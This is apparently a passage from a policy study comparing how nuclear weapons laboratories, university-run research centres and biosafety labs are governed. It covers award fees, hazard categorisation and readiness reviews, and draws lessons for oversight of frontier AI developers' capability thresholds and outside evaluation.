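NNSA declared a "first-degree performance failure" and paid the consortium $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). About $17 million of the possible total was a fixed fee, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout*, so the penalty also took money that did not normally depend on the grade. The $57 million withheld was still less than a quarter of the estimated cost of reopening WIPP.

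NNSA also refused to extend the consortium's contract by another year and revoked a one-year extension it had already granted, so the contract was due to end on 1 October 2017, according to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015). NNSA did not choose a replacement, Triad, until June 2018, and the consortium stayed until Triad took over that autumn, more than four years after the accident. The University of California was a partner in both the consortium and Triad, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*.

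Losing the contract probably hurt the consortium more than losing the fee, because the consortium left eight years before the final period it could have earned. The effect of the change on safety is harder to judge. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA* reported that Triad had made the laboratory a little safer but had more to do. The 2025 grades are consistent with that. NNSA praised Triad's radiation monitoring, but it also listed electrical shocks, torn gloves in the sealed boxes where staff handle plutonium, and repeated failures to isolate equipment from its power supply.

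### Grades that hardly move

Penalties as large as the one in 2014 are rare. In the 2025 financial year, seven of NNSA's eight sites earned between 89 and 92 per cent of their award fees, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. The eighth, Savannah River in South Carolina, was graded "Very Good", with no percentage given. For Triad, the difference between 89 and 92 per cent was worth about $850,000.

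High grades are not new either. Honeywell's subsidiary at Kansas City earned 90.9 per cent of its award fee in 2022, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *NNSA Publishes Fiscal 2022 Site Management Report Cards*.

The contractors may all be good at the work, and there is some evidence for this. Y-12 went 9.9 million working hours without an injury that kept anyone off work, and injury rates at the Nevada test site fell below their historical average. But NNSA's written comments are often harsher than its grades. It found "a lack of urgency and an insufficient institutional response" in several of Triad's construction projects, many of which were late and over budget. Yet its summary of the same goal states that "no significant issues in performance existed", and Triad received 75 per cent of the money.

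The Nevada contractor earned 85 per cent for running its site in a year with two near misses, which evidently counted against it only slightly. Somebody fired a gun without authorisation, and a pre-radiography check that people were clear of the area failed. NNSA's *Mission Support and Test Services, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) attributes both to complacency and a breakdown of safety controls.

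Grades do fall after a scandal. *NNSA Releases Detailed FY 2013 Fee Info for Weapons Complex Sites* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) reports that Y-12's previous operator earned only 57 per cent of its performance fee in 2013 ($43.9 million out of $76.6 million), while it was still recovering from a security breach in July 2012. So the fee works as a fine for conspicuous failures, but there is much less evidence that it separates a careful contractor from a mediocre one in a normal year.

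Fees tied to specific milestones vary more. Savannah River's contractor earned about $13 million of a possible $32 million in such incentives in 2025, the same year it was graded "Very Good" overall. But how demanding a milestone is depends on the schedule behind it. Y-12's contractor earned all of the $14.28 million on offer for meeting that year's milestones on the new uranium building, with no deduction for earlier delays. In December 2024, two months into the same financial year, the Energy Department had approved a revised schedule that had the building taking six years longer than planned. The delay could add as much as $3.8 billion to the cost, according to GAO. The contractor did make progress in 2025, bringing the forecast completion date forward by six months.

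### The case against the fee, from inside the agency

*Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a reform study written for NNSA by six officials, also recommended eliminating award fees. It drew on more than 250 interviews, mostly with senior people at the agency and its contractors, and concluded that the fee did not motivate most of the workforce, or even the most senior managers at the sites. The fee did matter to the parent companies' boards, and it pushed site managers to aim for high scores. With one exception, site leaders saw no substantial or lasting benefit from having a parent company.

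The interviewees also disliked how NNSA set the grades. Contractors considered the reports too subjective and too heavily influenced by the latest incident. Local officials' feedback during the year sometimes differed from headquarters' final verdict, and contractors had little chance to correct mistakes. Barela and colleagues recommended a fixed fee, or a much smaller award fee attached only to tangible priorities, with extra years on the contract as a possible reward. They would have kept award fees for complex construction.

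This evidence is weaker because many of the people interviewed were being graded, and few people in that position ask for more grading. Still, the complaint about boards fits the multitask model well, since a bonus can distort a site's priorities even if it doesn't motivate the people who work there.

NNSA kept the fee, and the team responsible told GAO that under federal rules an entirely fixed fee would be a smaller percentage and so too weak an incentive. NNSA nevertheless counted the reform as "implemented", a label it uses once a team has stopped taking significant action. It did change the grading process to give contractors a clearer idea of what it wanted, and began testing software to track feedback from its different offices.

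The agency's reason is not entirely convincing, because a larger fee is a better incentive only if it changes what the contractor does, and whether it would do so was the point in dispute.

Other arguments for keeping award fees are stronger. The study acknowledged that they had greatly increased the number of companies bidding for the contracts. Without a second bidder, an agency cannot credibly threaten to replace its contractor. An agency can also cut a fee quickly. NNSA punished the Los Alamos consortium within a year of the accident but took more than four years to replace it. Officials must also put their criticisms in writing in the yearly report, where Congress and local residents can read them. A fixed fee would not rule out such a report, but contractors might take less notice of it if their fee did not depend on it.

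The longer record contains little evidence that fees control costs. GAO has kept the Energy Department's contract management on its list of government activities at high risk of waste, fraud and mismanagement since 1990. In 2023 it judged that NNSA had met only one of the five criteria for improvement, commitment from the agency's leaders. That year it also found that 18 major construction projects were a combined $2.1 billion over budget. Smaller jobs overran too. The 252 fixed-price construction subcontracts GAO examined, which ended in the 2023 financial year, cost 14 per cent more than the contractors first estimated.

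The listing is a judgement on the department as well as its contractors, and some of the overruns come from changes in what the government asked for. No one has run the weapons complex without fees, so there is no comparison case. Still, if a 90 per cent grade meant that costs were under control, the auditors should have found fewer problems.

### What could do this job for an AI company

A government fee would be too small to matter much to a frontier AI developer. The whole award fee for running Y-12, the largest fee calculated here, would be less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales. In the pay equation, customers would set the reward for output, *b*, and the government could not lower it. The company would weigh any government bonus for careful testing against what it could earn by releasing the model sooner.

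A fee might still matter if an AI company ran a separate government laboratory whose managers had no share in the company's sales. Even then, the interviews at NNSA suggest that the company's board would care more about the score than the laboratory's scientists would.

Fines set as a percentage of revenue would at least grow with the company. But like the penalty at Los Alamos, they would usually come after the damage. Someone would also have to establish that the company was at fault, and the worst accidents could cost more than any company can pay.

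Withholding permission is a more promising substitute. If a company may not release a model, or use it for certain work, until it has met a safety requirement, every week of delay costs it sales. The penalty grows with the business, and nobody has to calculate it. Neglecting safety no longer frees up effort for earning money, because the company earns nothing from the model until it meets the requirement. Something similar already happens at Los Alamos, where the pause in plutonium work that began in 2013 held up experiments and forced the laboratory to renegotiate milestones.

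Measurement is again the weakness, because a company that has to pass a test will work on passing it, which may not be the same as making the model safe. Holmström and Milgrom's advice about dividing the jobs would help. The people who decide whether a model passes should work for someone other than the developer and be paid the same whichever way they decide.

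## Universities as operators

A university has no shareholders, so it should have less reason than a company to neglect safety to earn a fee. Governments have also hired universities for their access to recruits, their scientific standing and their independence from the sponsor. The longest trial of university management was at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear warheads. The University of California ran both alone for half a century.

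### What the government gets

University employment gave laboratory staff some protection from the sponsor, because the Energy Department could not dismiss them. After a suspected espionage case in 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson invited the director of Los Alamos, John Browne, to breakfast. Richardson arrived with television reporters and demanded on camera that Browne fire several people. Browne refused, as Pelfrey recounts. The university's president consulted an independent panel, then imposed reprimands and job restrictions that were harsher than the panel had suggested but stopped short of dismissal.

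Evidence of the recruiting advantage is harder to find. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy on the University's Relations* (1996) examined this advantage and estimated that the university's own people accounted for 34 per cent of Livermore's academic contacts and between 8 and 22 per cent of Los Alamos's. The rest were with other institutions. A private company ran Oak Ridge, the national laboratory in Tennessee, yet almost half the University of Tennessee's faculty in subjects such as physics and chemistry worked with it. This suggests that scientists will collaborate with a well-equipped laboratory regardless of who operates it.

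Universities are also used to leaving researchers alone, whereas a weapons laboratory needs people who will count disks, check invoices and insist on safety goggles. And Los Alamos and Livermore were so large that a 1970 faculty committee, chaired by the political scientist Paul Zinner, called them "veritable campuses in their own right".

### An absentee landlord

Zinner's committee, with one member dissenting, found nothing wrong in principle with the university running weapons laboratories. It objected that the university did little to manage them, calling the governing board's role "largely ornamental" and the university a "benevolent absentee landlord". It recommended closer supervision, as did most later faculty reviews.

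A 1989 committee went further and proposed that the university withdraw. Of the 4,791 faculty members who then voted, 64.4 per cent supported the proposal. The chair of the faculty's council reported the result to the governing board as 28 per cent for, 15 per cent against and 57 per cent "other", apparently counting people who had not voted as "other". The board still renewed the contracts.

The 1996 committee concluded that the university "does not actually manage the Laboratories". The laboratories' directors defined their own programmes and negotiated their budgets with the Energy Department. The university's chief administrators for the laboratories came from the laboratories and later returned to them, and its business office had hired another 30 to 35 people from the laboratories to help with oversight. The department also paid the legal bills, so if Los Alamos dismissed someone unjustly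 and spent $1 million defending the case, the university would lose no money.

Other professors thought this too harsh. The Senate's governing council wanted to keep the arrangement but change it, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *UC Should Retain Management Of DOE Labs, Council Says* (1996), and faculty polled that year favoured staying by 61 to 39 per cent. The university had also begun to supervise the laboratories more seriously. Under its 1992 contracts it agreed performance measures with the department, and the central office that oversaw them grew from one scientist and a secretary to more than twenty people.

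The university also had little room to manage. In 1995 a task force advising the Energy Department found that federal officials controlled so much of the work that the laboratories were virtually government-operated. The laboratory directors made other decisions themselves, so the university was responsible for the laboratories but had little authority over them.

### The disks that never existed

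Los Alamos had a series of security and management failures after 1999. In June 2000 two hard drives containing classified nuclear information went missing and were later found behind a copying machine. In 2002 a newspaper reported abuses of the laboratory's purchasing cards. Auditors reviewed 170,000 transactions and found $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in questionable ones, out of a purchasing budget of $120 million. The sums were small, but a university team also found that managers had not acted on more than 250 audit recommendations and had just fired two employees who had reported their suspicions to the Energy Department. Browne, the laboratory's director, resigned. In April 2003 the department decided to open the Los Alamos contract to competition for the first time.

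Pelfrey, who wrote her account at Berkeley, thinks the business failings were real but exaggerated. A senior Energy Department official did tell the university's board that the department shared the blame.

On 16 July 2004 the new director of Los Alamos, a retired admiral, suspended all but critical work after a laser partly blinded an undergraduate who wasn't wearing eye protection and two classified disks were found to be missing. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover it up. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that the laboratory had counted 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the past year, compared with 81 in the 2002 financial year.

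Investigators later established that the disks had never existed. Two employees had falsified an inventory sheet that listed them, according to the Associated Press's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. The laboratory had more than 80,000 classified disks and drives in late 2003, so losing track of a few was almost inevitable. By March 2005 it had cut its holdings to about 20,000 and moved them into 20 central vaults.

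Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted the safest ones first. Most office work resumed within a month, and most of the riskiest work resumed between October and February. Staff listed more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, over 400 of which had to be fixed before the affected work could resume.

Nobody knows what the shutdown cost, and GAO could not work it out because the laboratory had not recorded how people actually spent their time. The often-quoted $370 million is NNSA's upper bound, while the laboratory estimated $121 million. The two treated partial restarts differently. Suppose a unit spent $10,000 a day on labour and 40 per cent of its work was low-risk. Once that part resumed, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as lost, whereas NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the unit's last activity restarted. GAO did find that almost all the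 delayed programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, and that the weapons programme had moved only one major delivery date.

The government paid for nearly all of the shutdown. NNSA proposed to refuse to pay $14.3 million of the cost, and it and the university had still not settled that amount in November 2005. *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that some members of Congress wanted the university to pay more. But the contract allowed shutdowns for serious safety and security concerns, and NNSA officials had taken part in all the main decisions.

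### The university returns with partners

The Energy Department now wanted a company to handle the business side of the laboratories, and it raised the fee to attract one. The university's faculty supported bidding by three to one in a 2004 poll, but only about a quarter of them favored an industrial partner. The University of California Academic Senate's *Statement of the Academic Council on Interaction Between UC's Faculty and UC-Associated* (2006) explains that the university formed a company with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other firms so that it could qualify as a bidder. The company took over Los Alamos in June 2006, and a similar one later took over Livermore.

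The National Academies estimated that the change cost the two laboratories around $100 million a year, including extra pension contributions, but warned that costs before and after were hard to compare. Livermore's director thought his laboratory's overheads had risen by $130 million, while the Academies' committee estimated $70 million.

It is hard to find an improvement that matches the expense of industrial management, which was supposed to prevent security and safety failures. In 2006 a contract worker took classified information out of Los Alamos, the latest in almost a decade of prominent security incidents there, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). The pause in plutonium work followed in 2013, and the burst waste drum in 2014.

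In 2018 the companies left, and the university returned with two non-profit partners, the research institute Battelle and Texas A&M University. NNSA had told bidders that the winner must improve the laboratory's culture, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2022). GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) reports modest safety gains under the new team, Triad, including better reporting of problems. NNSA also paid less in fees.

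Los Alamos is not a clean test of universities against companies, because the University of California has been part of all three operators and most of the workforce stayed through both changes. Incident counts are also a poor guide, since a laboratory that starts to report incidents more fully will appear less safe. The record is still evidence against the belief that adding industrial managers would by itself make Los Alamos safe.

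### MIT gives up one laboratory and keeps another

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) faced its own dispute over weapons work in 1969, during the Vietnam War. Its Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge had designed the guidance systems for the Apollo moon landings and for the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. Protesters objected to the laboratory's work on Poseidon, a missile that could carry several warheads to separate targets. MIT's other big defence centre, Lincoln Laboratory in Lexington, worked mainly on radar and air defence.

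In October 1969 MIT's faculty voted to keep the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory but to look for civilian work for them (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). MIT's governing body then barred new work on systems meant for deployment as weapons. According to *Draper at 25*, the Instrumentation Laboratory's official history, a faculty-led committee, soon nicknamed the "Morals Committee", reviewed every research proposal from the two laboratories. It delayed a proposal to design the guidance system for the Navy's next missile, Trident, on which the Instrumentation Laboratory's future depended. In May 1970 MIT's president announced that Lincoln's programmes complied with the new rule and the Instrumentation Laboratory's did not. MIT renamed the Instrumentation Laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and made it an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973 (Morgan, O'Connor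 and Hoag, 1998).

MIT is the best example of a university doing what believers in academic independence hope for. It examined the purpose of the research and refused some of it. The Boston Globe (1971) reported that MIT would lose the $5 million a year that Draper contributed to its overheads.

The refusal did not stop the Trident missile. The Navy gave Draper responsibility for its guidance in 1971, while MIT still owned the laboratory, and deployed the missile in 1979. Many of the student activists had wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and convert it to peaceful work. When MIT gave up the laboratory, it also gave up its say over what the laboratory did. Morgan and colleagues list easier decision-making, outside the university's hierarchy, among the benefits of independence.

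MIT still runs Lincoln Laboratory, and the separate site lets it keep secret research off the campus. In its 2002 report, *In the Public Interest*, an MIT faculty committee warned that secret research on campus would divide colleagues into those with clearance and those without. Department heads would need clearances to judge their own staff, and officials might classify a student's half-written thesis. The committee recommended that no student should need a clearance for thesis work. It also thought professors could serve the government well as outside reviewers of secret programmes, because these often decline if nobody qualified examines them.

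### University-affiliated research centres

The university-affiliated research center (UARC) is a standard way for the Defense Department to keep military research inside a university. The department formally created this type of center in 1996, although some of the relationships date back to the Second World War, according to its *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*. The Congressional Research Service reports that there were 15 UARCs in May 2026, two more than in 2021. Their sponsors range from the armed services to individual commands such as US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces and sponsors a UARC at the University of Nebraska.

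A senior Pentagon official must approve each new centre after a competition. The sponsor can then give the centre work, typically worth more than $6 million a year, without further competition. In the 2023 financial year, federal agencies committed $355,000 to one centre and $963 million to another.

The sponsor does not have to approve each task in advance, which saves time and suits research that changes direction quickly. This arrangement also leaves more of the checking to the university, which is a weakness if the university supervises as lightly as the University of California did.

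### Dangerous germs on campus

Universities run many of the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and they usually want this research for their own purposes. The work is hard to reconcile with their commitment to openness. In 2002 an MIT committee accepted the safety rules for select agents but disliked the limits on who could work with the agents. It suggested that MIT might one day give up such research on campus.

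Boston University took the opposite course, and in 2003 won federal money to build a laboratory with the highest level of containment, BSL-4, in the city's South End. Residents sued in state and federal courts, arguing that officials had not properly studied what would happen if a pathogen escaped into a crowded neighbourhood. The university's own record weakened its position, because three of its researchers had caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, in another laboratory in 2004, and the public did not hear about it until January 2005.

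In 2006 a state judge found the environmental review inadequate, and the state's highest court agreed the next year. The National Research Council called a new federal risk assessment neither sound nor credible. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the building, finished a fuller assessment in 2012. Boston's public health commission, whose permission the university also needed, approved BSL-4 work in December 2017. Research at that level began in 2018, about ten years after the building was finished.

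During the long delay, the country could not fully use a laboratory it had paid for. But the residents were right that the early risk assessments were flawed, and the university had not caught the flaws itself. The pressure to do better came from neighbours, judges and outside scientists.

Texas A&M's failure was more basic. In February 2006 a worker there became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium on the select-agent list, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to it. The university did not report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although the law required it to. It also did not report blood tests showing that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, uncovered both cases in 2007 by requesting documents under Texas's public records law.

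The CDC suspended all of the university's select-agent research that June. CDC investigators then found missing vials, unapproved experiments and people working without authorisation. In 2008 the university paid a $1 million fine, the largest of its kind at the time. In 2018 it joined the team that NNSA chose to improve the culture at Los Alamos.

Academic independence did little to improve oversight in either case. Neither university had shareholders, but both wanted the grants and the prestige, which bad news threatened. A stronger argument for public universities is that open-records laws often apply to them. The Sunshine Project could not have used the Texas law to demand the same documents from a private company.

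### What a university could run in AI

No university can pay to train a frontier model. The leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing, more than the best-funded UARC received from the government for all its work in 2023. A university could operate machines the government bought, as the University of California did with the equipment at Los Alamos. But it would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and it would need the strict security that the University of California struggled to provide.

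Universities are better suited to testing other people's models. Testing takes far less computing than training, and it draws on their experience in critiquing each other's research. Researchers can study smaller models, or those whose weights are public, on an ordinary campus. For secret or unreleased models they would need a separate site like Lincoln, since many of the best graduate students are foreign and could not easily get a clearance. A UARC could provide the long-term funding. Howard University already has one for military systems that operate with little human control, under a $90 million Air Force contract reported by MeriTalk.

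However, a university that relied on a developer for computing time or grants would have much the same reason to avoid bad news as Boston University and Texas A&M had.

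## Sorting work by hazard and authorising it before it starts

Nuclear and biological laboratories, whoever runs them, decide in much the same way whether dangerous work may begin. Staff estimate how much harm the work could do and put it in a class with work of similar hazard. Each class has its own safeguards, and someone outside the project normally has to confirm that these are in place before the work starts. This spares low-hazard work from heavy checks, but work put in the wrong class will get the wrong safeguards.

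### Weighing a nuclear hazard

The Department of Energy classifies buildings at its nuclear sites mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sets out three categories. An accident in a Category 3 building could seriously harm people close by, in Category 2 the harm could spread across the site, and in Category 1 it could reach the public outside.

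Category 1 is mostly for reactors of 20 megawatts or more. For the other two categories, the standard lists a threshold quantity for each radioactive isotope. The Category 3 threshold is the amount that would give someone 30 metres away a radiation dose of 10 rem if an accident released it, about 16 times what the average American receives in a year from all sources. The Category 2 threshold is the amount that would give 1 rem to someone almost 300 metres away.

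Most buildings hold several isotopes, so the contractor divides the amount of each (*Q*) by its threshold (*T*) and adds up the results:

*S = Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + …*

If *S* is 1 or more, the building belongs in the category. Suppose a laboratory holds some plutonium-239, the main isotope in plutonium bombs. It also has a little americium-241, which builds up in plutonium as it ages, and a little tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads.

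| Isotope | Amount held | Category 3 threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 20 g | 38.2 g | 0.52 |
| Americium-241 | 0.3 g | 0.835 g | 0.36 |
| Tritium | 0.2 g | 1.6 g | 0.13 |
| Sum | | | 1.01 |

None of the three reaches its own threshold, but together they put the laboratory in Category 3. The Category 2 thresholds are much higher (1,090 grams for plutonium-239, for example), and the sum against them is only 0.04.

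Moving the tritium elsewhere would bring the sum down to 0.88, and the laboratory would no longer fall into any category. The standard allows this if the two buildings are physically separate, share no ventilation or process pipes, and would not both fail in the same fire. Splitting up the material makes a large release less likely, but it also gives managers a reason to keep each building just under the threshold.

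Plutonium needs a further check because enough of it in one place can start a chain reaction (criticality). The resulting burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. A building with that much plutonium goes into Category 2 unless the contractor can show that the nature of the work rules out a chain reaction.

The thresholds are less exact than they look because they depend on estimates of how much material would get into the air and what it would do in the lungs. In the 1992 edition of the standard, Category 3 began at 8.4 grams of plutonium-239. The 2018 figure is more than four times higher because the department adopted newer estimates of breathing rates and doses. Contractors may also adjust a threshold to suit the form of the material. Phosphorus-32 escapes less easily from a solution than from a volatile form, so the threshold for a solution could rise from 12 curies (a unit of radioactivity)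 to 600.

These estimates are open to dispute. Staff at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that reviews safety at nuclear weapons sites, objected to thresholds that NNSA had calculated for its own use. They thought NNSA's assumptions about how the lungs absorb radioactive material did not suit the material in the buildings. They warned that a building could be put in too low a category, and that its analysts might then miss safeguards it needed.

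### From a category to permission

A building in any of the three categories needs a "safety basis", which is an analysis of what could go wrong and a set of controls to prevent it. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), the contractor defines the work, identifies the hazards, assigns the category and writes a documented safety analysis. The department's *Documented safety analysis* requires this analysis to describe the building and the work, and to cover natural and man-made hazards.

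The contractor then turns the analysis into binding operating limits, called technical safety requirements. These might cap the amount of plutonium in a room or specify which ventilation fans must be running before anyone handles it. They also set how often staff must test the equipment. The department reviews the whole package and records its reasons for approving it. After that, the contractor may work only within the approved limits, and a breach can bring criminal penalties as well as fines.

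Buildings and experiments change after approval, so the rules include a procedure for what the department calls an "unreviewed safety question". The contractor must itself check, using a procedure the department has approved, whether a change could make an accident more likely or more serious, or create a kind of accident the analysis did not consider. If so, it needs the department's approval before going ahead.

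In 2020 the Department of Energy stopped requiring its own approval of each year's updated safety analysis. Critics feared that officials would find it harder to see how small changes added up. The department replied that it was better to approve each significant change when the contractor proposed it than to routinely review the same changes again. It agreed that the new rule made it more important for the contractor to screen changes well. The rule is sensible if that screening is good, but a change that the contractor wrongly considers minor may now go unexamined for longer.

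Before a facility starts up or restarts, a readiness review checks that the fans work and the staff know the limits, which an approved analysis does not prove. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026) sets out the current procedure. The contractor should give about 90 days' notice and submit a plan for the review. The reviewers normally spend a week reading documents, a week on site watching demonstrations and interviewing staff, and a week writing their report. Reviewers who disagree can write a minority opinion. The contractor must fix the problems that the reviewers say cannot wait, and a designated official must then authorise the start in writing.

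The reviewers can have ties to the work or to the contractor doing it. The leader of a department team must not review work they are directly responsible for, but the other members have to avoid this only "to the maximum extent possible". If a senior manager at the contractor authorises the start, the contractor reviews itself, using staff who are not directly responsible for the work.

The new order, approved on 5 August 2026, also covers fewer buildings. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) applied to Category 3 buildings as well, but the new order no longer requires a readiness review for them. The department's regulations still require them to have an approved safety basis. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), also published in August, the department announced a wider effort to remove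 "outdated and duplicative" requirements and give scientists more time for research. An accident in a Category 3 building is unlikely to hurt the public. It could hurt mostly the workers inside, who have lost a check that the controls described on paper exist.

### The plutonium facility stops work

The Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos (PF-4) had safety rules and permission to operate when its own director stopped much of its work in 2013. The rules limit how much plutonium workers may put in one place and how close together the pieces may be, to prevent a chain reaction. In August 2011, technicians broke these limits by lining up eight plutonium rods to photograph them, though nobody was hurt.

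Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviewed the laboratory's precautions against chain reactions in May 2013. In a letter, the board (2013) reported significant breaches of federal requirements and industry standards. Some of the problems were long-standing, and the board took this as a sign of flaws in both federal oversight and the contractor's self-monitoring.

The laboratory's director had already paused the work on 27 June after talking to operations staff and considering recent assessments, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *TA-55 Conduct of Operations and Criticality Safety Programmatic Pause* (2013). The Exchange Monitor's *PF-4 in Full Operation at LANL* reported that the causes included managers' weak commitment to preventing chain reactions and the departure of important safety staff.

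Restarting took far longer than the three weeks of a normal readiness review. The laboratory resumed some lower-risk work first. In 2014 the board's chairman questioned the evaluations meant to support restarting the remaining work, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB Raises Questions about Efforts to Restart Operations at LANL’S PF-4*. He said they had to "unambiguously demonstrate" that no chain reaction could start, even if something went wrong that could credibly happen. That September the National Nuclear Security Administration (2014) was still sending the board plans for the processes that had not resumed.

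The Department of Energy's *Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Restart* (2016) examined the laboratory's efforts to correct the weaknesses. It found significant improvements in how workers followed procedures and labelled material. Later that year, NNSA announced that the facility was back in full operation. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* disputed that, describing the facility as only partly active. James McConnell, NNSA's head of safety, told the Center's reporters: "What we didn’t have was the quality program that we want."

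PF-4 had been authorised all along. A check before start-up cannot guarantee that people will still follow the limits years later, especially if the specialists who understand them have left. The written limits still helped by giving the board's staff something definite to compare the work with. Without them, the laboratory could have treated each breach as a difference of professional opinion.

### Biosafety levels

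Quantity is a poor measure of a germ's hazard because germs multiply, so a single vial may be as dangerous as a freezer full. Biologists instead judge the hazard by what the germ does to people and what the staff will do with it. The main American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which the CDC and the National Institutes of Health last revised in 2020. It describes four biosafety levels (BSLs).

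| Level | Typical germ | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand-washing, no food or drink |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could create airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, and cabinets for all open work |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone, and air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

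The laboratory uses a risk assessment to decide which level applies. It considers how severe the disease is, how it spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. It then considers the procedures, because centrifuging a sample or growing large volumes can put more of the germ into the air, and needles and infected animals add other dangers. It also considers the staff's skill. The guide tells laboratories to review the result with a biosafety professional, and usually with the institution's biosafety committee, before the work begins.

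The same germ can therefore need different levels for different jobs. A clinic can test blood for HIV at BSL-2, but a laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated amounts should use BSL-3. In its 2020 laboratory biosafety manual, the WHO moved away from fixed levels because too many laboratories had assumed that the germ alone determined the level. It now recommends core precautions for every laboratory, and further ones where the risk assessment shows they are needed.

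Biosafety levels grade containment regardless of an experiment's purpose, so a secret weapons programme could meet every BSL-4 requirement. Both of the teams that made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals worked in BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions. The BSL-3 requirements covered how to contain the altered virus, but deciding whether to make it or publish the method takes a separate review of the experiment itself.

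### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, openly borrowed the idea of biosafety levels. It defined AI safety levels (ASLs) by how dangerous a model could be. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its then-current models in ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own. The company had not yet defined ASL-4. It promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

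In October 2024 Anthropic began to define capabilities and safeguards separately, using "capability threshold" for what a model could do and ASL for the safeguards it needed. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company rewrote the policy again in February 2026. It withdrew its promise to pause on its own, arguing that doing so could leave the field to less careful developers, and committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

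OpenAI has a similar system, the *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could create new ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards during development. An internal safety group advises, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, whereas the Energy Department's rules do not let a contractor put more plutonium in a room because another laboratory has done so.

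The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for models that might undermine human control. The company aims to test often enough to get a warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Its internal councils review the response.

All three companies therefore set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. The most important recent case is Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and build safeguards. The threshold is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on its expectations and its overall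 rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Five days earlier METR, an independent evaluator, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

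Anthropic's decision to act on an expectation was cautious, like the nuclear practice of classifying a building before it opens. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that an outside reviewer can correct a company's view of itself. But METR had no power to declare the threshold met or to stop any work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster, so the public cannot check the estimate properly.

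### Testing a model that already exists

A contractor can weigh plutonium before it enters a building, but an AI company finds out what a model can do mainly by testing it during or after training. By then the company already has the model, and a thief could copy the weights while the tests are running. A rule that only restricts release therefore comes too late to prevent theft or dangerous use inside the company.

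Computing power is the closest thing in AI to grams of plutonium, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Hatz notes that several proposals treat the supply of advanced chips much as nuclear agreements treat fissile material. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a finished model can be made more dangerous with little or no further training. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques for improving finished models, such as giving them tools or better prompts. Most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and they usually cost little.

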